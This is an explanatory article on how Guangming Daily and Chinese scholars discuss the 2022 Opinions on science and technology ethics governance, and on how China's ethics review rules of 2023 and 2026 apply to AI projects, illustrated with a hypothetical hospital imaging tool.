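# Guangming Daily on China's 2022 Opinions on science and technology ethics and their application to AI

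## The newspaper and the 2022 Opinions

Guangming Daily is a national newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, written mainly for people in universities, research, education and the arts. In March 2022 the central offices of the party and the government issued the Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance (the Opinions), the policy behind China's present system of ethics review. The three fields it names are the life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence. Scholars have written in Guangming Daily to explain the policy and apply it to AI.

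In the Opinions, the Chinese term *keji lunli* (science and technology ethics) means the values and rules of conduct that people must follow in research, technical development and similar work. The term therefore covers gene editing, animal experiments and machine learning.

### A party paper for intellectuals

The China Democratic League, one of several small parties that exist alongside the Communist Party, founded the paper in Beiping (now Beijing) on 16 June 1949 with the approval of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The philosopher Feng Youlan and the writer Ba Jin contributed in its early decades. Lingua Sinica's profile of the paper, *Guangming Daily*, dates the end of this looser arrangement to the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957. The authorities labelled 18 staff members "rightists", including the editor-in-chief, Chu Anping, and two party departments then took over direct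 supervision. The Central Committee took formal charge in November 1982, and its Central Publicity Department has managed the paper since 1994, according to State Media Monitor's profile, *Guangming Daily* (2025, updated to August 2026).

Public money pays for much of the operation. The paper's first newsprint tender of 2026 had a budget of about 106 million yuan, all from state funds. The paper reports a print circulation above one million. *Original Source*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the paper is widely distributed to government bodies, enterprises and state-run universities.

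State Media Monitor rejects the view, held by some observers, that Guangming Daily has an independent streak. That view rests on "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", an article of 11 May 1978 that helped to start the debate that preceded China's reform era. The senior party figure Hu Yaobang had reviewed the text beforehand, and the Central Party School had printed it in an internal journal the previous day. In its report for 2025, the paper promises to explain the party's theories and decisions and to "guide and serve" intellectuals. Its editors check copy in three stages, partly to catch political errors. When the paper publishes a scholar's article, the editors have judged it acceptable, but it is not an official interpretation. Such a paper is unlikely to publish open rejection of the Opinions, and its authors are more likely to differ in what they stress.

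### How to recognise the paper's own articles

Scholars write in Guangming Daily columns with fixed labels, such as 学思践悟 (roughly "study, reflect, practise, understand"). In that column, Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026) discusses closing the AI divide between countries. It opens with a passage from Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference and draws policy proposals from it. Jiang Yong's *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance", 2026) starts from the same speech. Ding Yihao's *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* ("Advancing global AI ethics governance together", 2026) does too, but more briefly.

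The column 学术争鸣 ("academic debate") has more room for philosophy. In Guangming Daily's *人工智能“技术自主性”的三重审思* (2026), Zhang Min asks whether AI's apparent autonomy is self-rule or rule from outside. Zhang draws on Marxist theory to argue that it combines the two, within limits set by human purposes and social conditions. Four of these five authors hold posts in a school of Marxism or a centre for party theory. The fifth, Zhu, is a university lecturer, and none of the five lists a post in computing or law.

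The essays are short. The national office for social science planning asked scholars to contribute to its pages in Guangming Daily, under labels such as "expert viewpoint" and "research and countermeasures". Its call for contributions, *“国家社科基金”专刊、专栏征稿启事* (2012), set a length of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and asked for a clear viewpoint in plain language. An essay of that length can state a position but is too short to document the case for it.

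The paper's website, gmw.cn, mixes such essays with material from elsewhere, so a search there for AI ethics brings up much that Guangming Daily never wrote. A signed essay has several marks, and Jiang's shows all of them:

- the column label in heavy brackets at the top;
- a line that begins with 作者 ("author") and gives the writer's name and post;
- a source line that reads 光明网-《光明日报》, the website followed by the newspaper;
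- a closing line with the date and page of the print edition, here 11 September 2026, page 6.

The closing line is the most reliable of these marks because reposts tend to keep it. China Youth Online's repost of Ding's essay names only the website as its source, and only the last line shows that the essay ran in the newspaper, on page 6 of the 20 October 2026 issue.

Staff reports open with the formula 本报讯 ("this paper's news") and the reporter's name in brackets, as in Wang Qinghuan's item on the front page for 7 January 2014 (Guangming Daily, 2014).

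The source line of a reprint names another outlet, and a Xinhua item also opens with the agency's dateline. Nothing else on the page reliably shows that a piece is a reprint. *科技与伦理如何同行* (2026), on technology and the privacy of the mind, has a named author, Shao Chunbao, and reads much like a Guangming Daily essay, but it comes from People's Daily Overseas Edition. *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), an interview about living with thinking machines, comes from the same outlet, so "this paper's reporter" means a reporter for People's Daily Overseas Edition. Wang Liang's *人工智能何以向上向善* (2026), on how AI can do good, appears on the website's Theory channel but comes from Chinese Social Sciences Today.

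The web staff also produce original items, credited only to the website. One is Guangming Online's *2026网安周｜读懂AI决策逻辑，莫让算法推荐“牵着走”* (2026), a video script about recommendation algorithms. Only signed essays and staff reports count as the newspaper's own writing.

### What the Opinions contain

The General Office of the party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions. The legal database AGORA lists a draft for public comment, dated 28 July 2021, as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). A Central Committee commission on reform then approved the Opinions at its 23rd meeting, as Wang Xiaoli notes in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, an article on the ethics of biotechnology. Xinhua published the full text on 20 March 2022 as *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022). China Justice Observer, a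 legal website, describes the Opinions as the country's first national-level guiding document on science and technology ethics.

The two offices begin by admitting that Chinese innovation is moving fast and raising more ethical problems, while the institutions are unsound, the rules incomplete and progress uneven between fields. Their stated aims are to control risk, benefit humanity and achieve self-reliance in science and technology, so ethics in this policy is meant to support innovation as well as restrain it.

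Five requirements describe how officials and institutions should govern:

- **Ethics first** (*lunli xianxing*): prevent problems at the source and apply ethical demands throughout research and development.
- **Law and regulation**: work within the rules, and speed up legislation on ethics governance.
- **Agile governance**: watch for risks and adjust methods and norms quickly as technology changes.
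- **National conditions**: build a system that fits China's stage of development, society and culture.
- **Open cooperation**: exchange with other countries and contribute Chinese proposals to global governance.

Some of these requirements can conflict. Statutes are slow to change, while agile governance needs rules that officials can revise quickly. The two offices do not say which should take priority.

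The Opinions then set out five ethical principles for scientific work. *Advancing human wellbeing* means that science should promote economic development, better livelihoods and environmental protection. *Respect for the right to life* covers physical and mental health, dignity, privacy, participants' informed choice and the treatment of laboratory animals. *Fairness and justice* means respecting religious and cultural differences and preventing discrimination and bias. *Reasonable control of risk* requires researchers to assess uncertainty and guard against misuse. *Openness and transparency* calls for public involvement and a mechanism for disclosing projects that raise major or sensitive ethical questions.

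Much of this vocabulary comes from medical research. The words "algorithm" and "data" do not occur in the Opinions, and an author applying the principles to AI has to make the connection, most easily through privacy and discrimination.

The philosopher Ji Haiqing (2022), in *论科技伦理的治理创新*, finds two shifts in the Opinions that make the connection to AI easier. The first is from reacting to harm towards governing the whole process from the source. The second is from research ethics, which covers the professional conduct of scientists and engineers, to technology ethics, which also covers what products do once people use them. The second shift matters a great deal for AI, since many familiar complaints concern systems already in use.

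### Who does what

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee guides and coordinates the system, and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs the committee's secretariat. Other member bodies write norms, supervise ethics review and handle education within their own areas of responsibility. Local governments and the departments in charge of each industry oversee their own territory or sector and report to the committee.

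The committee's members include government officials, scientists and scholars who write in newspapers. Wenhui Bao (2024), a Shanghai daily, identified the vice-minister of science Qiu Yong as the committee's deputy head and the engineer Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, as head of its AI subcommittee. According to AI-HSS (2025), a humanities and technology institute, Sun Chunchen is also a member. He is president of the Chinese Ethics Society and wrote an essay on the Opinions.

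Primary responsibility lies with the universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do the work. They must identify and deal with ethical risks in their own projects, set up ethics review committees "according to actual conditions" and give those committees what they need to work independently. They are also the first to investigate their own violations. Each institution therefore supervises work that may bring it money or prestige, and local and industry authorities are the main outside checks.

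The Opinions also instruct journalists to report ethical questions in science accurately and objectively, and to avoid *fanhua*, applying the label "ethics problem" too widely. This gives Guangming Daily, whose editors already screen copy for political error, a reason to be cautious about alarm over AI.

### The three passages on AI

AI appears three times in Xinhua's text, each time third in a list after the life sciences and medicine.

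The most consequential passage requires institutions working in these fields to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. A second passage promises ethical norms and guidelines for the key fields. The last covers the 14th Five-Year Plan period (2021 to 2025), when the government was to concentrate on research into ethics legislation for these fields and turn important norms into national laws and regulations in good time.

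The Opinions require an AI company to set up a committee only if its research involves sensitive areas, and they do not define "sensitive". The Chinese sentence joins the two conditions, and so does one English version, the Chinese central government's *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022). English readers can easily misread the duty if they use the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the General Offices' *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). It applies the duty to institutions active in the named fields "or whose research involves" sensitive areas, which would require every AI company in China to have a committee.

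The rules on approval have a similar gap. A committee must approve work that involves people or laboratory animals. For other projects, the Opinions ask for "risk assessment or review" without specifying which. Under the 2022 text alone, a team that trains a model without human participants could therefore do only a risk assessment. The national committee was also to draw up a list of high-risk activities, and institutions would have to register any activity on it.

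### What force an "opinion" has

In China the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules. An opinion (*yijian*) is a policy document rather than any of these. It contains instructions for officials, including which rules to write. The government calls the Opinions "guidelines" on its English website, gov.cn. The passage on turning important norms into law also suggests that the Opinions lack the force of law, since norms that already had it would not need this step.

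An opinion from these two offices still carries great weight inside the state. They issued the 2022 Opinions with a notice requiring every region and department to carry them out. By 12 October 2022 the party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2022) had issued implementing opinions that assign tasks to offices within the academy. Local plans could take longer. The Shenzhen government office's *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), which cites the Opinions as one of its bases, dates from November 2024.

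Under the Opinions, authorities, funders and employers may stop a project, recover grants, withdraw awards, cancel professional qualifications or bar a researcher from publicly funded work for a time. Party members also face party discipline. The Opinions tie these penalties to existing laws and rules. Several of the penalties depend on public money or a public post, so they put less pressure on a private company that pays for its own AI research.

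A ministry's measures (*banfa*) are more concrete because they turn general duties into procedures, but they still rank below a law. Article 1 of the Review Measures (Ministry of Science and Technology, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知*, 2023) cites as its basis both the Opinions and the Science and Technology Progress Law, which provides the legal authority that the Opinions lack.

### From the Opinions to rules on AI

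| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2022 | Publication of the Opinions |
| 7 September 2023 | Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, from ten national bodies; publication on 8 October |
| 2025 | Draft measures on ethics review and services for AI |
| April 2026 | Final text of the AI measures, also on a trial basis |

General review rules thus took about eighteen months, and rules specific to AI took another two and a half years. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), published in Xinmin Evening News on 22 October, discussed individual articles of the draft well before it was final.

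The four Guangming Daily essays by Jiang, Ding, Zhang, and Ai and Zhu appeared between 11 September and 19 November 2026, after every document in the table. They are evidence of how scholars wrote about AI in the paper that autumn, but not of what it printed in other years.

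## AI beside gene editing in the commentary on the Opinions

Almost two years before those four essays, Guangming Daily ran *科技伦理为何如此重要* ("Why science and technology ethics matters so much", 2024) by Sun Chunchen, president of the Chinese Ethics Society. The essay discusses the Opinions and mentions AI in only part of one sentence. Huanqiu, the website of Global Times, reposted it on 12 December 2024 and credited Guangming Daily. The repost lacks the closing line that gives a print date and page, so Guangming Daily may have run the essay on an earlier day.

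Sun wrote the essay after a conference in Shanghai on science and technology ethics "across boundaries". His own society co-hosted it with the computer scientists' federation and a national ethics society that was still "in preparation". The Opinions had called for the ethics society in 2022, but it was not founded until 27 November 2026, at Fudan University, as Wen Jinghua and Fan Xianglong report for Xinhua in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026). The field was still building its institutions in 2024, and much of Sun's essay argues for building them.

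### Sun's argument

Sun starts with nearly the same definition of science and technology ethics as the Opinions, but he adds that the rules govern how people treat one another, society and nature. He also adds the application of technology to the list of activities. The official list is open-ended and leaves room for application, but naming it helps with AI, because a bank can build a credit-scoring system without hurting anyone and then cause harm by using it to refuse loans.

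It follows from the definition that scientists and companies should avoid harm to life, health and mental wellbeing "to the greatest extent", which allows for some risk. They must also respect dignity and privacy, a duty Sun does not qualify in this way.

Sun uses AI as an example of the harm that comes with progress. He says it raises social problems, naming algorithmic discrimination (in which an automated system treats some groups worse than others) and the protection of privacy. In the same sentence, he says that gene editing and genetic enhancement (changing genes to improve people rather than to treat disease) carry uncertain ethical risks.

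Sun separates the two technologies too neatly. Gene editing has already caused a scandal, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. AI also involves a lot of uncertainty, because developers often cannot predict what a large neural network will do in a new situation. By attributing only familiar harms to AI, Sun makes it look like the better understood of the two.

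Without ethical justification and argument, Sun writes, nobody can draft reasonable norms or supervise innovation effectively, and the public will question frontier research. He therefore wants ethicists to study problems ahead of time and their work to feed into standards, guidelines and legislation. He gives no example of a rule that failed for lack of ethical argument, so his claim remains an assertion. In the academic journal article *论科技伦理的四大转向*, Cao Gang (2025) also thinks the field has neglected its ethical dimension, and he puts an "ethical turn" first among the four changes he wants.

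By contrast, Wang Shuo (2026), a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, finds the traditional normative approach too weak to guide governance in practice and calls for surveys, case studies, data analysis and simulated experiments. Wang's demands are compatible with Sun's, though different people would get the funding and posts under each. To judge whether a hiring algorithm is fair, a company needs an argument about what fairness requires and then a measurement of what the algorithm does. Sun deals almost entirely with the argument.

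In the last part of the essay, Sun calls for philosophers, lawyers and sociologists to work with scientists and engineers during projects, so that they can foresee and weigh risks together. He puts particular hope in a professional master's degree in applied ethics, which the education authorities added to the national catalogue of graduate subjects in 2022. Its graduates would take part in projects from beginning to end and counter the tendency to treat ethics governance as a technical matter.

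Sun says that traditional ethics, as a single discipline, cannot cope with the new problems, yet the catalogue places the degree under philosophy. A graduate who must question an engineer about training data will need some knowledge of computing, but Sun does not say what the students should learn. He also heads the ethicists' national association, so he has a professional interest in this plan.

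### Precaution or *xianzhan*

Sun asks in the essay whether planners designing a major new project should mainly follow *fangfan yuanze* (防范原则) or *xianzhan yuanze* (先占原则).

*Fangfan* means "to guard against", and *fangfan yuanze* is the precautionary principle. In its usual form, it holds that when an activity threatens serious harm, people should not wait for full scientific proof before acting to prevent it.

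*Xianzhan* is harder to translate. Sun uses the word once, with no definition and no English equivalent. *Xian* means "first" and *zhan* means "to occupy" or "to take possession". Chinese lawyers use the compound for the rule that whoever first takes possession of an ownerless thing becomes its owner. There are at least three ways to put Sun's phrase into English:

- "Pre-emptive principle" is close to the characters but misleading. English readers would take it to mean early action against a danger, which is what precaution already means.
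- "Proactionary principle" supplies a proper opposite. The philosopher Max More coined the term in the 2000s for the view that freedom to innovate comes first and that those who want restrictions must justify them. But Sun does not cite More, and the translation would credit him with a doctrine he may not have had in mind.
- "First-mover principle" keeps the idea of getting there before others and commits Sun to less.

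The third seems the best working translation, and the context gives it some support. In the preceding paragraph, Sun writes that Chinese innovation is entering more "no-man's-land" (*wurenqu*) and that China aims to become a world power in science. The metaphor suggests land that one can be first to occupy, though this is still an inference.

The translation changes what the dispute is about. If *xianzhan* means moving first, the objection to precaution is that a country that holds back lets its competitors take the lead and perhaps set the standards. In More's version, the dispute is about the burden of proof and would arise even if China had no rivals.

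Under the precautionary principle, a laboratory planning to train a model whose abilities it cannot predict would wait until it had safeguards against the worst plausible outcomes. A first-mover would train the model now and deal with problems as they appeared. Waiting can deprive people of real benefits because of a harm that never comes, while moving first can lead millions of people to use a system before anyone has found its flaws.

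Sun leaves the choice open, and the Opinions do not settle it either. "Ethics first" stresses prevention, which leans towards precaution, but the two offices also ask officials to unite the promotion of innovation with the prevention of risk. And "ethics first" mainly settles when people must raise ethical questions, not how much risk they may accept, so a committee could examine a project on its first day and let it go ahead at full speed. Sun seems aware of the gap, because he next asks how to understand and practise "ethics first". He then closes the passage without returning to the hard choice, hoping instead for "benign interaction" between ethics and innovation, a phrase that the Opinions also use.

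Gao Wen, the engineer who heads the national committee's AI subcommittee, described a similar split three months earlier at a forum that Wenhui Bao covered. He said some scientists want full vigilance now, while others think technology has not yet reached the point where anyone must brake. Gao did not take sides. He argued that the practical course either way is to design a switch into AI, as carmakers fit brakes before a car goes on the road.

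His answer is more concrete than anything in Sun's essay, and it would let development continue while people kept the power to stop it. But the approach depends on someone noticing the danger in time and on the switch actually shutting the system down. It also does little for the two AI problems that Sun names. Turning off a discriminatory system does not help the people already denied jobs and loans, and a leak of private data is just as hard to undo.

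### The first responses in academic journals

Other scholars had taken up the Opinions long before Sun. An editor's note in the journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (2022) describes an "upsurge" of academic activity and lists four meetings between March and September 2022. The first took place on 31 March, eleven days after Xinhua published the text. Three dealt with the state of ethics education and the design of courses. Sun thus shares a concern with training that academics had voiced from the start.

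The early articles tend to list AI with other new technologies. Cao Xiuying, Wang Xing and Lü Dong (2023) begin *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* by naming AI, synthetic biology and human enhancement as fields that raise ethical challenges. Cao worked in the newsroom of Science and Technology Daily, and the other two worked at the National Natural Science Foundation, a major research funder. They propose general remedies, such as better training, stronger supervision of ethics review and more international cooperation.

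In an article published in the journal of East China Normal University in September 2022, Ji Haiqing reads the Opinions as widening research ethics to include the ethics of technologies in use. He argues that the use of new products now frequently causes ethical problems, so a code of conduct for scientists and engineers is no longer enough. He wants governance to concentrate on human enhancement and on ethics dumping, the practice of moving research that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker rules. Neither is specific to AI. His reasoning covers AI only because AI systems are products that people use, and it would also cover a brain implant.

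These articles were written for other academics, and they are longer and have more room for theory than a newspaper piece. They are not evidence of what Guangming Daily itself printed in 2022 and 2023.

### Whether AI is a special case

The fullest argument that AI differs in kind also comes from an academic journal, Chinese Science Bulletin. In *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024) describe three ways in which current technology disrupts the old order. First, technology used to replace physical work and now replaces mental work. Digital systems and AI take over parts of learning, thinking and control, which challenges the special position people hold because they can understand and decide. Second, people used to reshape external nature and can now reshape their own bodies through gene editing, synthetic biology and brain-computer interfaces. Third, technology has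 become part of the basic structure of society, as in smart cities, and brings its designers' preferences with it.

AI therefore differs from gene editing in that it takes over things people do rather than altering people themselves. Li and Liu draw too sharp a line between replacing the limbs and replacing the head, since calculating machines took over a good deal of mental work long before modern AI. Their point is stronger when they speak of decisions, because a calculator does not decide, for example, who gets a loan.

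Li and Liu, both at Tsinghua, also describe uncertainty as a problem for AI as well as biology. They call the opacity and unpredictability of neural networks one of AI's most urgent problems, and they add that traditional deterministic testing may no longer work. Such testing depends on a system continuing to behave as it did in the test. If it doesn't, an ethics committee cannot rely on pre-release test results alone.

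Yet Li and Liu do not give AI a higher rank than the life sciences. They list six features of the new ethical problems and apply them to emerging technologies in general:

- the problems arise earlier, at the stage of basic research;
- they spread across many industries and levels of society;
- they disturb basic ideas about morality and human nature;
- their outcomes are less certain;
- they demand more specialised knowledge;
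- they vary with the setting in which people use the technology.

The last two features support having separate rules. Li and Liu say that limited information makes accurate, uniform ethical principles hard to achieve because the risks differ so much between technologies. Yet they recommend that interdisciplinary review groups help draw up universal principles for China and the world, and they do not explain how to reconcile the two positions. A possible answer is to share broad principles across fields and write detailed rules for each one, which is roughly what the Chinese authorities later did.

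Li returns to the replacement of human work, now focusing on its social effects, in *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识* (Wang Shuo, Wen Kanxiao and Li Zhengfeng, 2024). The three scholars ask how to restrain the exploitation of workers through technology and stop technology from widening the gap between rich and poor. The social problems with AI that Sun discusses in his essay are discrimination and privacy, and he does not mention employment.

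There are still good reasons to keep AI and biology together. Wang Xiaoli points out that both turn people from the subjects of science into its objects, as when a geneticist alters a patient's cells or a company builds a product from its users' behaviour. In *前沿科技的伦理风险*, Lu Xiao, Liu Huihui, Li Rui and colleagues (2024) accept that fields differ but include a category for risks that arise when technologies combine. For example, if medicine and AI had separate committees, each might examine only half of a brain implant that relies on AI to interpret signals.

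Rule-makers have since moved towards special treatment for AI. Under the 2025 draft of the AI measures, which Xinmin Evening News discussed, reviewers would consider matters such as whether a system's workings are explainable and whether investigators can use its logs to trace responsibility. In Guangming Daily, Jiang's and Ding's essays of autumn 2026 deal only with AI, and Zhang considers whether AI could be a new "knowing subject", a question that does not arise for gene editing. These pieces are too few to show a change in the newspaper's outlook, especially since Sun had set out to defend the whole field and was therefore likely to give AI less space.

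## Ethics committees and the review of AI projects

AI and gene editing have shared one review procedure since the Review Measures took effect on 1 December 2023. The Measures specify who sits on a committee, what applicants must submit and how long a decision may take, all of which the Opinions left open.

### Which projects need review

Review is compulsory for research with human participants, experiments on animals and any other work that laws or state rules specify. It is also compulsory for projects that do not directly involve people or animals but could pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

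An AI project can come under these rules in two ways. Using personal data counts as research with human participants, so a team that trains a model on patients' records needs approval even if it never meets a patient. A team that uses no personal data may still need approval if its system could, for example, disturb public order. Under the Opinions, such projects could undergo either risk assessment or review. The Review Measures require a risk assessment for every project, and any project in the categories above must then go to a committee.

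The researchers do that first assessment themselves, using a method their institution's committee has drawn up. An engineer who sees no risk to public order in a recommendation algorithm may therefore never apply for review.

### Who sits on the committee

As under the Opinions, an AI developer must set up a committee only if its research is ethically "sensitive", a term that is still undefined. But an institution that has no committee, or whose committee is unable to do the review, must ask a qualified committee elsewhere, in writing, to do it.

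A committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years and may be reappointed. They must include specialists in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the institution. Members with a conflict of interest must withdraw from the case.

At least five members must attend a meeting, each of these groups must be represented, and two-thirds of those present must agree to any decision. At a five-member meeting, four votes are enough. The Review Measures do not set the number of outsiders, so four employees can approve their own institution's project even if the only outsider present objects.

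### A hospital's diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital wants to develop software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, with funding from a software company. The team plans to train it on 40,000 old scans and then have radiologists use it with new patients for a year.

The project uses personal data and involves patients, so its leader must apply for review. The application includes the research plan, the likely ethical risks, the measures to control them and an emergency plan. The team must describe its experience and ethics training, name its source of funds and declare conflicts of interest. These disclosures should reveal the company's role. The team also attaches the consent form and an account of where the scans came from.

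The committee asks whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. Under a separate criterion for data and algorithms, the team must follow national rules on data security and personal information, and its algorithm must be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. For this hospital, "fair" might mean checking whether the software misses more tumours in women, or on images from older machines. The Review Measures contain no test of fairness and no acceptable error rate, so much depends on whether a committee member thinks to ask about such differences.

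Consent is also difficult. New patients can sign a form, but some of the patients in the 40,000 old scans will have moved away or died. The rules require only that consent be obtained in a compliant and appropriate way.

The committee can approve the project, approve it once the team has revised it, ask for a revision and a fresh review, or refuse. Here it might approve the project only if radiologists read each scan before they see the software's marks, so that they don't simply follow the software. If the committee refuses, it must give reasons. The team can appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.

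A shorter procedure allows two or more members to decide. It can be used for projects that carry no more risk than daily life or a health check-up, for small changes to approved projects, and for routine follow-up. The hospital might try to use it for the training stage, which involves only old scans. The reviewers can approve a project themselves, but if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it, the case must go to a full meeting.

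After approving a project, the committee must check on it regularly and can suspend or end it. The team must report changes that could alter the risk, such as retraining the software on scans from another hospital.

The main time limits are as follows:

| Step | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Committee's decision | 30 days after it accepts the application |
| Opinion of outside experts, where required | 30 days after the request |
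| Emergency review, including any outside experts | 72 hours |
| Follow-up of an ordinary project | at least every 12 months |
| Follow-up of a project on the special list | at least every 6 months |

### The second examination by outside experts

The special list names seven kinds of research that need a second examination. Four belong to biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos and treating patients with brain implants. The other three bring in AI:

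- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The second AI item covers systems that influence the public, whether or not they harm individual users. A popular chatbot or news feed could qualify. Ethics review of these systems also serves the state's interest in controlling public opinion.

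After an institution's ethics committee gives a preliminary opinion, the institution asks the local or industry authority to convene at least five experts from outside the committee. They check whether the first review followed the rules and whether its judgement was reasonable, taking account of China's technological development needs. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on that opinion. If the committee approves the project, the institution has 30 days to register it on a national platform.

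The hospital's tool probably does not need this second examination as long as a radiologist decides every case. If the hospital later lets the software clear normal-looking scans without a doctor, the third AI item would probably apply, but the hospital's own committee decides whether it does. If the committee reads "highly autonomous" narrowly, the hospital avoids an outside check and saves up to a month.

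Anyone may report a violation, and starting listed work without the second examination is punishable under other laws and rules. But no outside expert routinely looks at the projects a committee has left off the list. This seems to be the weakest point in the procedure, because the committee decides which projects go to the experts who are meant to check its work.

### What the 2026 AI Measures add

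The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued the trial measures on ethics review and services for AI (the 2026 AI Measures). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, dates them to 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced them on 3 April. The science ministry headed the list of issuing bodies in 2023, so the lead has passed to the industry ministry.

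The 2026 rules supplement the existing ones. The Review Measures let industry authorities make special provisions for their own fields, and these provisions take precedence if they keep to the spirit of the general rules. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), calls the 2026 text an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework.

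"Extension" is a fair word, because much of the procedure has not changed. A question-and-answer guide to the final text in the trade paper China Electronics News lists three kinds of AI project that need outside experts, and they match the three AI items of 2023 word for word. The authorities therefore left the vague phrase "highly autonomous" unchanged, although AI agents had become far more common in the meantime. The outside experts still have 30 days, and listed projects still need follow-up at least every six months.

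The clearest change is that an institution can now entrust the review to a service centre instead of using its own AI ethics committee. In 2023 the authorities had spoken only of "exploring" specialised and regional review centres. The 2025 draft already included the outsourcing option, according to the summary introducing CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The wording of the title changed from "management services" in the draft to "review and services" in the final version.

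Reviewers also have more specific questions to ask about AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that they should focus on human wellbeing, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. They must also examine how developers select training data. A committee reviewing the hospital's tool would now have to ask why the team chose those 40,000 scans and whose bodies they show. In 2023, its only basis for asking this was the general word "fair".

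One chapter deals with services, which according to China Electronics News include technical standards, risk monitoring, testing, certification, advice and training, with extra support for small and medium-sized firms to lower their compliance costs. The government thus treats ethics review partly as a skill that companies lack and others can provide.

Putting this into practice will take time. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme to find workable ways of providing ethics reviews and services, in provincial-level regions that already host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the programme. Companies in other regions may have to wait for a well-developed service centre.

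### Guangming Daily on medical imaging and high-risk AI

On 27 August 2026, the medical subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee published ethics guidance on AI in medical imaging, almost exactly the hospital's kind of project. The guidance covers work from basic algorithms to clinical trials and the move into medical practice. Guangming Daily reported on it the next day in *人工智能医学影像研究有了伦理指引*, a staff report by Yang Shu on page 8.

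Under the guidance, AI has a supporting role, and a doctor must make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. Patients have a right to know what the software does in their care and what its risks and limits are, and to choose whether to accept AI-assisted diagnosis. Researchers must protect scans and health data from collection to destruction, and give people a way to grant and withdraw authorisation.

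This would settle some questions that the general rules leave to the hospital's committee. Letting the software clear scans without a doctor would conflict with the guidance, however the committee interpreted "highly autonomous". The hospital would also need to offer an ordinary reading to patients who refuse the software. Withdrawal is harder to arrange, because deleting a scan from a database does not remove what a trained model has learned from it.

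The rule that the doctor makes the final decision also has a weakness, which the newspaper does not mention. A tired radiologist may accept whatever the software marks, in which case the software in effect makes the decision. Yang explains the guidance clearly but quotes no doctor, patient or committee member, and the article reads much like an official announcement.

Three weeks earlier, Guangming Daily had printed an essay by Zheng Qinghua, an engineer and the party secretary of Tongji University. In *贯通创新、治理和共享 护航人工智能行稳致远* (2026), he argues that a model's success on a test set does not show that it will work steadily in the real world. He writes that society can adopt a technology only when its worst performance is reliable, no matter how good its best is. This is a useful standard for an ethics committee. If a hospital reports that its software finds 95% of tumours on average, the committee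 should also ask how well it does on the worst machine with the least typical patients.

Zheng wants governance to be more or less strict depending on a system's field of use, reach and degree of risk. He would place heavier safety demands on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and public decision-making, and leave "general, assistive" applications reasonable room for innovation. These categories can be hard to separate. The hospital's tool, for example, assists a doctor but is also used for medical diagnosis. It belongs in the stricter group because of the harm it could cause.

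*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), a Xinhua report of 30 November that the paper's website reprinted, covers ethics guidance on developing intelligent robots. The national committee's AI subcommittee wrote the guidance and the science ministry published it. Robots must identify themselves as robots, and people must be able to interrupt or stop them. For robots that offer long-term companionship, developers must assess the risk of emotional dependence and provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise the system for longer use or stronger attachment. Reviewers can check compliance with that last rule in a company's design documents and performance targets, which is much easier than deciding whether a product "respects dignity".

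### Formality and competence

All these rules depend on committees that take the work seriously and understand it. The law scholar Zhao Jingwu argued in 2025 that review is often a formality and that committees should be compulsory only in sensitive fields. In 2026 Liu Junrong, a scholar of medical ethics, pointed out that some committees are less competent than others.

The procedure partly supports Zhao's complaint. An institution appoints and pays for the committee that reviews its projects. The application consists of documents, and a practised team can write a risk plan and a consent form without changing the project. Outside members, the rule on conflicts of interest and the second examination all work against this, but the second examination applies only to listed projects. Figures on how often committees refuse or amend AI projects would help show how common the problem is. The authorities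 may have some of these figures, because every institution must report on its committee's work by 31 March each year.

Zhao's remedy resembles the existing rules, which also make committees compulsory only for sensitive research. The dispute is therefore largely about what "sensitive" should mean. With a short, clear list of fields, a small software firm would not have to find seven suitable committee members, and the remaining committees would have more reason to take each case seriously. But more would depend on the initial sorting of projects, which researchers do themselves.

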